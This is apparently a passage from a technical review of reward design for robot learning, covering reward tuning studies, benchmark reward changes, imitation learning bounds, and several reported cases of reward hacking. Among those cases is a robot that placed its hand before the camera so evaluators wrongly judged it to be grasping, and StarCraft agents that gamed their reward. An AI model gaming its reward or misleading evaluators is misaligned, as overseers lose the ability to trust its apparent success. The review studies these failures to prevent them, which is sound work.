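$$r = 0.001\,r_{\text{touch}} + 2.5\,r_{\text{press}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{coll}}$$

The touch term increases towards 1 as any part of the arm gets closer to the button, the press term is how far the button has moved down, and the collision term increases towards 1 with the force on the rest of the box. Pressing the button down 2 cm adds 0.05 per step, while a collision force of 20 newtons subtracts about 0.15. An arm that explores at random near the box will often bump into it, so it can lose a lot of reward before it learns that pressing the button adds any.

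Braun and colleagues then sharply increased the collision penalty and compared two methods. Domino, an existing method, trains several policies at once and rewards them for differing from one another. Under the larger penalty, its policies stopped interacting with the box, and their returns ended up near zero. The researchers' own method first searches over whole smooth motions, then trains policies using the best motions as examples. All of its policies still pressed the button. Their returns also fell, but remained much higher than Domino's.

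Pressing the button was therefore still the better choice under the larger penalty. Domino failed at exploration, even though the reward was dense, because its policies learned to avoid contact before they learned to press. The experiment covers one task with five runs per method, but the problem is familiar in robotics. A robot hits things when the penalty is too small and avoids touching anything when it is too large.

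### Trial and error

Designers mostly choose these weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. Language models can now carry out the same process.

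The researchers tested whether a reward chosen like this works only with the algorithm the designer happened to use. They called this overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well on its training data and badly on new data. Their test task was a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another, and walls in between. The agent is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

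A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues picked each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning, a basic value-learning algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by the task metric. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the reward functions again.

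The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because averages over ten runs are noisy and noise pushes tau towards zero. But in a repeat with 1,000 runs, one reward function produced about 94,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training with a discount factor of 0.8 and only about 13,000 with 0.99, a gap that is not due to noise.

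They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions handwritten by experts. Agreement between pairs of algorithms was highest for PPO and a closely related algorithm, at 0.25, and ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 for the other five pairs. The best reward function for both PPO and the related algorithm was the task metric without any shaping.

### What the experts wrote

The handwritten rewards came from a study of 30 people with research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry Thirsty task, with a bonus for the ten best agents. They tried about four reward functions each. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric, yet 97% of the participants added reward shaping.

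Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was correct in at least the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the person had rejected did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000. The test is fairly easy to fail, because a better result with just one of the three algorithms counts as overfitting, and it ignores how the final reward did with the participant's own settings.

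More seriously, 53% of the 30 participants submitted a reward that did not encode the task. In at least one layout, the best possible policy for such a reward did worse on the task metric than the best policy for the metric itself, so no improvement in the algorithm could fix the problem. The errors depended on the layout, so a participant who happened to test on an easy one would have seen nothing wrong. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

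### Judging each step separately

Booth and colleagues traced most of these errors to one habit. In the study, 83% of the participants ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number to match. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The result was this reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
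|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Each number seems reasonable alone, but the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

Even a successful trip to the food can earn less reward than staying at the water. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller version of the grid. The agent first walks nine steps hungry but not thirsty, which earns 2.7. It then eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10, and walks back thirsty and hungry for nine steps, which loses 9. The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, while staying at the water for the same time earns about 4.8, even if the agent is thirsty on one step in ten. This calculation also overestimates the trip's average reward, because about 60% of the time the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. On the task metric, however,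 the trip scores about 10 and staying at the water scores 0.

The participant had judged how good each state was, while the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. A mildly good state that the agent can stay in indefinitely may therefore earn more total reward than a very good state that it can only visit briefly. Giving a reward of 0.5 for holding the cube near the target is the same mistake. The reward seems fair because holding the cube there is better than leaving it on the table, but the arm can collect it 200 times by hovering, for a total of 100.

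Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. One participant explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for exactly that state. That reward failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

Hungry Thirsty is one small gridworld, and a robotics team would spend more than an hour on a reward. But a manipulation reward usually has more than four numbers to set, and many robot tasks lack a task metric that is as easy to calculate. Booth and colleagues suggest that researchers define two rewards, one to state the problem and one to tune for the algorithm. They can then change the tuned reward freely and still judge every policy by the original.

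### Two sets of rewards for the same robot tasks

Researchers also use shared reward functions to compare algorithms, so changing the reward can distort the comparison. This happened with Meta-World, a popular benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Its developers replaced all the reward functions after its release, and some researchers later compared new results with published ones without noticing that the rewards were different.

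*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how both sets of rewards came about. The developers wrote the original rewards for one pick-and-place task and adapted them to the other tasks by removing steps. These rewards guided the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any walls, move above the goal and go down again. On some tasks, maximising this reward never led to a high success rate. The reward's scale also varied between tasks, reaching about 1,200 per step on the pick-and-place task.

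The new rewards combine scores between 0 and 1 for a set of conditions, such as whether the gripper is holding the object. The combined reward reaches 10 per step when the arm has solved the task. The developers tried to avoid specifying how the arm should move, although they kept some information about important intermediate states. They found that a maximum of 10 worked much better than a maximum of 1. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, so the difference came entirely from how the algorithm learns.

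McLean and colleagues ran the same algorithms on both sets. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of three methods that each learned ten tasks at once.

| Method | Original rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Most of the apparent progress from Soft Modularization, with a published success rate of 71.8%, to the newer MOORE, with 88.7%, came from a change of reward. The figure for MOORE came from the new rewards and the one for Soft Modularization from the original ones. When both methods used the same rewards, Soft Modularization did slightly better than MOORE with the new rewards and ten points better with the original ones.

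The researchers think reward scale explains much of the difference between the two columns. One value network has to predict returns for all ten tasks, which is harder when some tasks have far larger rewards than others. In their experiments, the network's prediction error was much higher with the original rewards.

The new rewards also came from trial and error. The developers wanted PPO to solve each task within 20 million steps, and when it didn't, they could add conditions to the reward until it did. PPO eventually reached about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. All three methods in the table improved with the new rewards, although they build on a different algorithm. A reward tuned with one algorithm can therefore help others, even though Booth and colleagues' argument implies that it might suit little besides PPO. It may help some methods much more than others, as PaCo gained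 47 points and Soft Modularization gained 13.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can look for some of these mistakes without training a policy. One way is to calculate the total reward for a few imagined attempts, as in the examples of hovering and moving back and forth. Muslimani and colleagues turned this idea into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of recorded attempts from best to worst. The computer ranks the same attempts by their return under the proposed reward and discount factor, and then compares the rankings with a version of Kendall's tau:

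$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Suppose a person ranks placing the cube above hovering, and hovering above doing nothing. The hovering reward ranks hovering first, then placing, then doing nothing. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the score is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. Because the score compares whole attempts, it reveals errors that the designer can't see by looking at one step at a time.

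Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and chose the one they thought would train the better agent. They also had a ranking of 12 attempts, supposedly from an expert. Without the score, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. With it, they chose correctly 93% of the time and reported less mental effort.

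The conditions were favourable. Participants chose between two existing rewards instead of writing their own, and the researchers produced the expert's ranking from the true task metric, so it contained no human mistakes. A real expert would also need time to watch and rank the attempts.

Checking a reward function against recorded attempts also depends on which attempts are in the set. If none of the 12 recordings shows an arm moving back and forth in front of the cube, a function that gives a high reward for this motion can still get a perfect score on the check. The designer could add such a recording, but only after thinking of the problem.

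*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates the search for difficult cases. Its method treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wants, reliable only in situations the designer has already considered. It keeps a range of possible rewards that fit this evidence and searches for a new situation that would best narrow the range. The designer then revises the reward to work there, and the process repeats. In a simplified driving task, the current reward tended to fail in the proposed situations, and the car's behaviour in new situations improved faster than without this help. The search needs a simulator that can produce the difficult situations, and a person still has to recognise bad behaviour and find a reward that prevents it.

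## How does a slightly wrong reward produce the wrong behaviour?

A training algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase reward, and the reward is its only information about the task. If unintended behaviour also earns high reward, the algorithm may find that behaviour before it finds what the designer intended.

### Three robot cases

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, and one version of the reward gave the arm the following amounts on each step.

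| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers positioned around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The middle condition tests for grasping. The researchers reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But while they were designing these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick over, because the grasp reward used the wrong reference point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down.

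As with the button-pressing arm in the previous section, the policy with the highest reward was probably still the intended one. With the values in the table, a flipped brick earns at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 per episode, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100. The robot didn't learn to stack because flipping is much easier to discover.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written formula with a reward model trained on people's judgements. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to every step, and training adjusts it so that this formula predicts the choices:

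$$\hat P[\text{clip 1 preferred}] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1}) + \exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}$$

If the predicted rewards $\hat r$ add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Meanwhile, training adjusts the policy to maximise $\hat r$.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had a single camera view and couldn't tell the difference. Training reinforced whatever they preferred, so the robot could learn this behaviour without any notion of deceiving them. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

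The third case, one of 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), concerns a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk. The standard task is to move forward as fast as possible, and the episode ends if the torso drops below a set height. In work published in 2024, Batra and colleagues removed the height rule to see what would happen. Their algorithm looks for many different gaits and sorts them by how much of the time each foot is on the ground. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time. Without the rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

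Batra and colleagues wanted unusual gaits, so this was a discovery for them. But the height rule normally looks like a way to save computing time, and a designer could remove it without realising that it was what required the robot to stay upright.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides reward errors into three kinds. Its examples come mainly from traffic, but all three kinds can also occur in tabletop robot tasks.

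A reward has the wrong weights when it measures everything the designer cares about but gives some of it too much or too little importance. Suppose the designer considers a collision as bad as 20 seconds of delay. The training reward subtracts 0.1 per second, so it should subtract 2 per collision, but it subtracts only 0.2. If avoiding a cup takes a five-second detour, the arm loses 0.5 by going around the cup and 0.2 by hitting it, so the arm learns to hit the cup.

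A reward uses the wrong concept when it measures a substitute for what the designer wants. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error. For example, a designer who wants a towel folded might reward the arm for reducing the towel's visible area, but the arm can do that by crumpling the towel into a ball. The flipped brick is another example, because the reward measured the height of one face instead of whether the brick had been grasped.

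A reward has the wrong scope when it measures the right thing at only some of the places or times that matter. If the collision penalty covers the gripper but not the elbow, the arm may learn to push cups aside with its elbow.

### What happens with more capable agents

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so accurate rewards become more important as algorithms improve. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each faulty reward and evaluated them on a separate reward that they designated as the true one. Within each setting, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

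| Kind of error | Faulty rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine rewards are too few to show which kind of error is most dangerous, but one traffic task shows how a sudden drop can occur. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. With small networks, a car on a ramp learned to merge onto the highway, but with larger ones it stopped on the ramp and never merged. Stopping can earn a higher reward. Suppose ten cars are driving at 20 metres per second and would slow to 18 if an eleventh merged. The average would be 18 if it merged at that speed and 200/11, or about 18.2, if it stayed stopped, although its passengers would never arrive. Tests on the small networks would not have revealed this behaviour.

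Pan and colleagues also tested measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They list this error as harmless, so the counts in the table may be too low. In traffic, more precise control lowered the true reward while the training reward stayed about the same. Better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic task. The traffic and pandemic results are weaker evidence for the loophole explanation because the policies were not clearly getting better at the faulty reward.

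Greater capability sometimes helped. When the Riverraid reward favoured surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and got higher game scores. The results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the true reward was cost, and many doctors would judge it differently.

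In most cases, the faulty and true rewards had a strong positive correlation across attempts by the same policy, even when optimising the faulty reward reduced the true one. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies from the first 1% of training. A designer who compares the two rewards on early attempts may therefore conclude that the faulty one is safe.

### When is a reward hackable?

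Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy on an imperfect reward could make it worse on the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the training reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if it contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

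$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A training reward can be hacked if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the training return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A training reward that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice about each room. A training reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

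Even the first reward becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time. The first policy scores higher on the training reward, 0.5 to 0.4, but lower on the true reward, 0.5 to 1.4.

The main theorem generalises this. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that may choose at random. If two rewards are unhackable on the set of all such policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same return, or they rank all policies identically:

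$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \iff J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi') \quad \text{for all } \pi, \pi' \in \Pi$$

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Small changes to the policy can shift these counts in many directions. If the two rewards weight the counts in ways that lead to different rankings, some small shift will raise one sum and lower the other.

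Multiplying the true reward by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies, as does potential-based shaping under the conditions in the previous section. Restricting the set to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the restricted set still contains every small variation on some policy. The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies. If at least two policies in such a set behave differently, there is always an unhackable training reward that is not constant and does not rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

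The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but training may never make that switch, and the loss of true reward could be tiny. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do badly on the training reward and very well on the true one. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, noting that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable when only two policies are considered, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward.

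### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

A related problem is that a learned reward model can have a low average error on its data and still produce a policy whose true return is far below the best possible. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, where regret is the shortfall in true return.

Suppose the true reward is 1 on every step with the cube on the target and 0 otherwise. A designer tests a reward model on 10,000 camera frames, and it is correct on all but ten. In those ten frames, the gripper hides the cube and the model outputs 0.9 instead of 0, so its average error is 0.0009. In a 200-step episode, a policy that places the cube on the target halfway through earns a total reward of 100. A policy that moves the gripper in front of the camera and keeps it there earns almost 180 from the model,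 but its true reward is 0. Training on this model therefore pushes the policy toward hiding the cube, which happened in only ten of the test frames.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In this example, an error below 0.0005 would limit the model's average score on the ten hidden frames to 0.5, so blocking the camera could no longer earn more than placing the cube. But if only one of the 10,000 frames showed a hidden cube, the error would have to be below 0.00005. They also prove that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

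Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in the Atari game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy had moved on to situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. They concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout training. This is much easier with a simulated game than with a robot whose reward model is fixed before training starts.

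### Inverse reward design

He and Dragan's method, described in the previous section, treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) earlier used the same idea to make the robot itself cautious in unfamiliar situations.

In their model, the reward for an attempt $\xi$ is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the attempt, such as the number of steps and collisions, and $w$ gives their weights. The designer intends the weights $w^*$ but writes $\tilde w$. The probability of writing $\tilde w$ depends on how well it works in the training environment $\tilde M$:

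$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

The expectation is the true reward a robot following $\tilde w$ would earn there, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$, given the reward the designer wrote.

Suppose a designer tests a reward on a table with only cubes, and the robot later works on a table with a wine glass. The weight on touching the glass made no difference in the tests, so the written reward gives no evidence about what it should be. Suppose the plausible weights are 0, −5 and −50, and each step adds −1. A direct path takes 10 steps and touches the glass, so its total reward is −10, −15 or −60. A detour takes 16 steps and avoids the glass, so its total is always −16. A robot that follows the written reward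 literally takes the direct path, because that reward has no term for the glass. A robot that compares the worst cases takes the detour, because −16 is better than −60.

Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer's map contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test map added lava. An agent that optimized the reward as written drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave conflicting readings in some cells. The first agent went to those cells, and the second went to a target where both sensors agreed. The method also worked in harder versions where the designer had not built a lava detector and the agent had to reason from raw readings.

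Inverse reward design was tested in gridworlds, which are much simpler than a kitchen. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so the researchers used approximations. The cautious robot may also avoid new things that would have been useful. The method assumes that the written reward works reasonably well in the training environment, which was not true for the flipped brick because the reward had already failed during training. Inverse reward design would treat the flip as evidence that the designer wanted the brick upside down.

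In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer also compares candidate reward functions, chosen to be as informative as possible. This did substantially better than the original inverse reward design method in test environments. It also relies less on a single written reward, though the designer still has to recognise which candidate is better.

### Telling reward hacking from failure to learn

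An arm that never learns to grasp and an arm that flips the brick both have a stacking success rate of zero. Comparing the training return curve with the task metric curve usually tells the two failures apart.

If both curves stay flat, the robot is failing to learn. Popov and colleagues saw no progress on the full stacking task when they rewarded only success. They then kept that reward but started episodes at points along successful attempts by an already trained controller. Every run learned to stack within a million steps, so the reward had been adequate and exploration had been the problem.

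In a typical case of reward hacking, the return and the task metric both rise at first, and then the task metric falls while the return keeps climbing. Choosing the saved policy with the highest return would then mean choosing one of the worst at the task.

A return that rises and levels off while the success rate stays near zero is harder to interpret. The designer can calculate what a successful attempt would earn under the training reward and compare it with what the robot is earning. In the previous section, the arm earned 100 for hovering near the target and would have earned 10 for placing the cube, so better training would only make it hover more reliably. Flipping the brick earned at most 37.5, while stacking it would have earned more than 100, so better exploration might have solved the problem even with the faulty reward term.

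Popov and colleagues also had an arm that held the brick but didn't stack it, because it would have lost the grasp reward before it got the stacking reward. With the values in the table, the arm would lose 2.5 in reward over a ten-step gap and recover it within four steps of stacking. The reward therefore still favoured stacking, but the arm was stuck on a poor policy.

The curves are less useful when the task metric has the same loophole as the reward. If the evaluators in the grasping task had also measured success from the camera image, both curves would have risen. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in which researchers trained agents to fight battles in StarCraft II. The reward was rising, and the researchers thought training was working. When they watched the agents, they found them leaving the area where the training program controlled them, a learned behaviour that let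 the game's built-in AI take over the fighting.

Sometimes the task metric is impractical to measure often. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without it by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They reported results for three detectors on five tasks, scoring each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and the best detector varied from task to task. A designer would have needed to know the kind of failure in advance to choose the right one.

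## How far can human demonstrations stand in for a reward?

A person who cannot write a reward function for a task can often still do the task, or steer a robot through it by remote control. A demonstration is a recording of what the robot observed and did during such an attempt. Demonstrations can replace the reward altogether, or they can help a robot learn from a sparse reward for success. In recent experiments on precise assembly, robots that used both demonstrations and a reward did far better than robots that learned by imitation alone.

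### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning turns demonstrations into a supervised learning problem. The dataset $D$ consists of states $s$ paired with the actions $a$ that the person took in them. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared difference between its actions and the person's:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$$

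The formula has no reward term, and the robot makes no attempts of its own during training. VLAs learn mostly this way, from very large datasets.

The imitation loss can differ from the task metric, just as a hand-written reward can. A 2 mm error adds the same amount to the loss in mid-air as at the mouth of a socket, where it ruins the attempt. Inconsistent demonstrators also cause a problem. If half steer 10 cm to the left of a cup and half 10 cm to the right, the average action has the lowest loss, and it sends the robot straight into the cup. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, can represent both routes.

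### Compounding errors

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The chance of a 200-step episode without a mistake is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Many mistakes would be harmless if the robot corrected them. But the demonstrations cover only the states the person reached, so a small mistake can put the gripper somewhere unfamiliar, where the policy is more likely to make another one.

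In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a worst-case bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Each of the $T$ steps has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If the policy disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

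$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with $T^2$ because the first mistake can happen on any of the $T$ steps, and every step after it can also go wrong. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, a policy that recovers immediately from every mistake makes 0.2 mistakes per episode on average, while one that never recovers spends an average of about 19 steps in failure. The bound is 40 steps, and it quadruples if the task becomes twice as long. In some problems, the number of failed steps does grow quadratically.

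### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects data in the states that the robot itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
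5. Repeat, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the gripper drifts and the expert can bring it back in five steps, $u$ is about 5 and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If the wrong action knocks the cube off the table, the expert can't recover either, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

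People find it awkward to specify the right motor command for a recorded image. In HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, a person instead watches the robot and provides corrections by taking control when it does badly.

### Why continuous actions make imitation harder

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. That suits a choice between left and right, but it also counts a mistake when an arm moves 3.1415 cm instead of 3.1416 cm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the average distance from the expert's action shrinks as $1/n$ with $n$ examples, while the mistake rate $\epsilon$ stays at 1. The bound is then $T^2$, which is useless because the total cost can never exceed $T$.

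They then measured error by distance and found a worse result. They constructed a family of systems that look easy to control. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. Yet for any learning method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, the family contains a system on which the error in use is at least about

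$$1.05^{\,T} \times (\text{the error achievable on the expert's own states})$$

up to a constant factor and a ceiling. At 200 steps, $1.05^{T}$ is about 17,000.

The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the recordings. The expert's way of reacting to a disturbance in one system would make errors grow in the other. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both but would imitate the expert poorly. The theorem restricts only the kind of policy, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. Adding rewards to the recordings therefore does not solve the problem if the robot never tries anything itself.

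This is a worst case, and cloned policies often work on real robots. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that other kinds of policy can avoid the bound, including diffusion policies and policies with action chunking. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time. But all the learned policies ended with larger errors than sending the system random commands or none at all.

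Better data can also help. If the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path, errors compound only to a limited extent under plain behaviour cloning. Skilled demonstrators tend not to produce such data, because they rarely make the mistakes that the robot needs to learn to recover from.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it. If the robot can practise, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. The inferred reward may also still apply when the objects move and the recorded motions no longer fit.

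The difficulty is that many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Ng and Russell, who formalised the problem in 2000, required that the expert's policy have at least as high a return as any other policy under the inferred reward $R$:

$$J_R(\pi^*) \ge J_R(\pi) \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

A reward of 0 everywhere passes this test because every policy then has the same return. If a useful reward passes, so do its positive multiples and versions with potential-based shaping, which are harmless because they leave the optimal policies unchanged. Other rewards agree with the demonstrations but lead to different behaviour in new situations.

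Suppose a person always steers the arm around a red cup, which takes 14 steps, when the direct path through the cup would take 10. If each step carries a penalty of 1, any extra penalty above 4 for taking the direct path explains the detour, so the demonstrations are equally consistent with extra penalties of 5 and 500. If a new table layout makes the detour 20 steps longer than the direct path, an arm with the penalty of 5 hits the cup and an arm with the penalty of 500 goes around it. The demonstrations also don't show whether the person was avoiding cups, red things or that part of the table.

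Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the probability of a demonstration $\xi$ is proportional to $\exp R(\xi)$. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make a demonstrated detour no more likely than the direct path. But the method cannot separate two features that always occur together. If every demonstration detours around the same red cup in the same place, a thousand more like them would not show whether the person was avoiding cups or red objects. A few with a blue cup or a red napkin could, but the designer has to suspect the ambiguity to collect them, much as a designer checking a written reward has to think of the right test cases.

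### Demonstrations as experience

A reward for success specifies only the goal, while a demonstration shows one way to reach it. Many algorithms can use both because they are off-policy, meaning they can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. They store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the buffer contains demonstrations that end in success, the value network can learn which states lead to reward before the robot has earned any.

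DDPGfD (Večerík et al., 2017) put demonstrations into the buffer in this way. DAPG (Rajeswaran et al., 2018) used them to initialise the policy with behaviour cloning, then trained it using a policy gradient with an extra term that pulled the policy towards the demonstrated actions. This pull weakened as training went on.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) dropped both the cloning phase and the pull toward the demonstrations. Its algorithm, RLPD, takes half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts. Without this split, 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, mixed into a buffer with 32,000 of the robot's own steps, would make up about 6% of a random batch.

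RLPD also has to stop the value network from overestimating actions that are missing from its data. If the network gives some of them very high values, the policy learns to choose them, and bootstrapping spreads the errors to other states. RLPD uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and limits the size of its output. It also trains ten value networks instead of the usual two.

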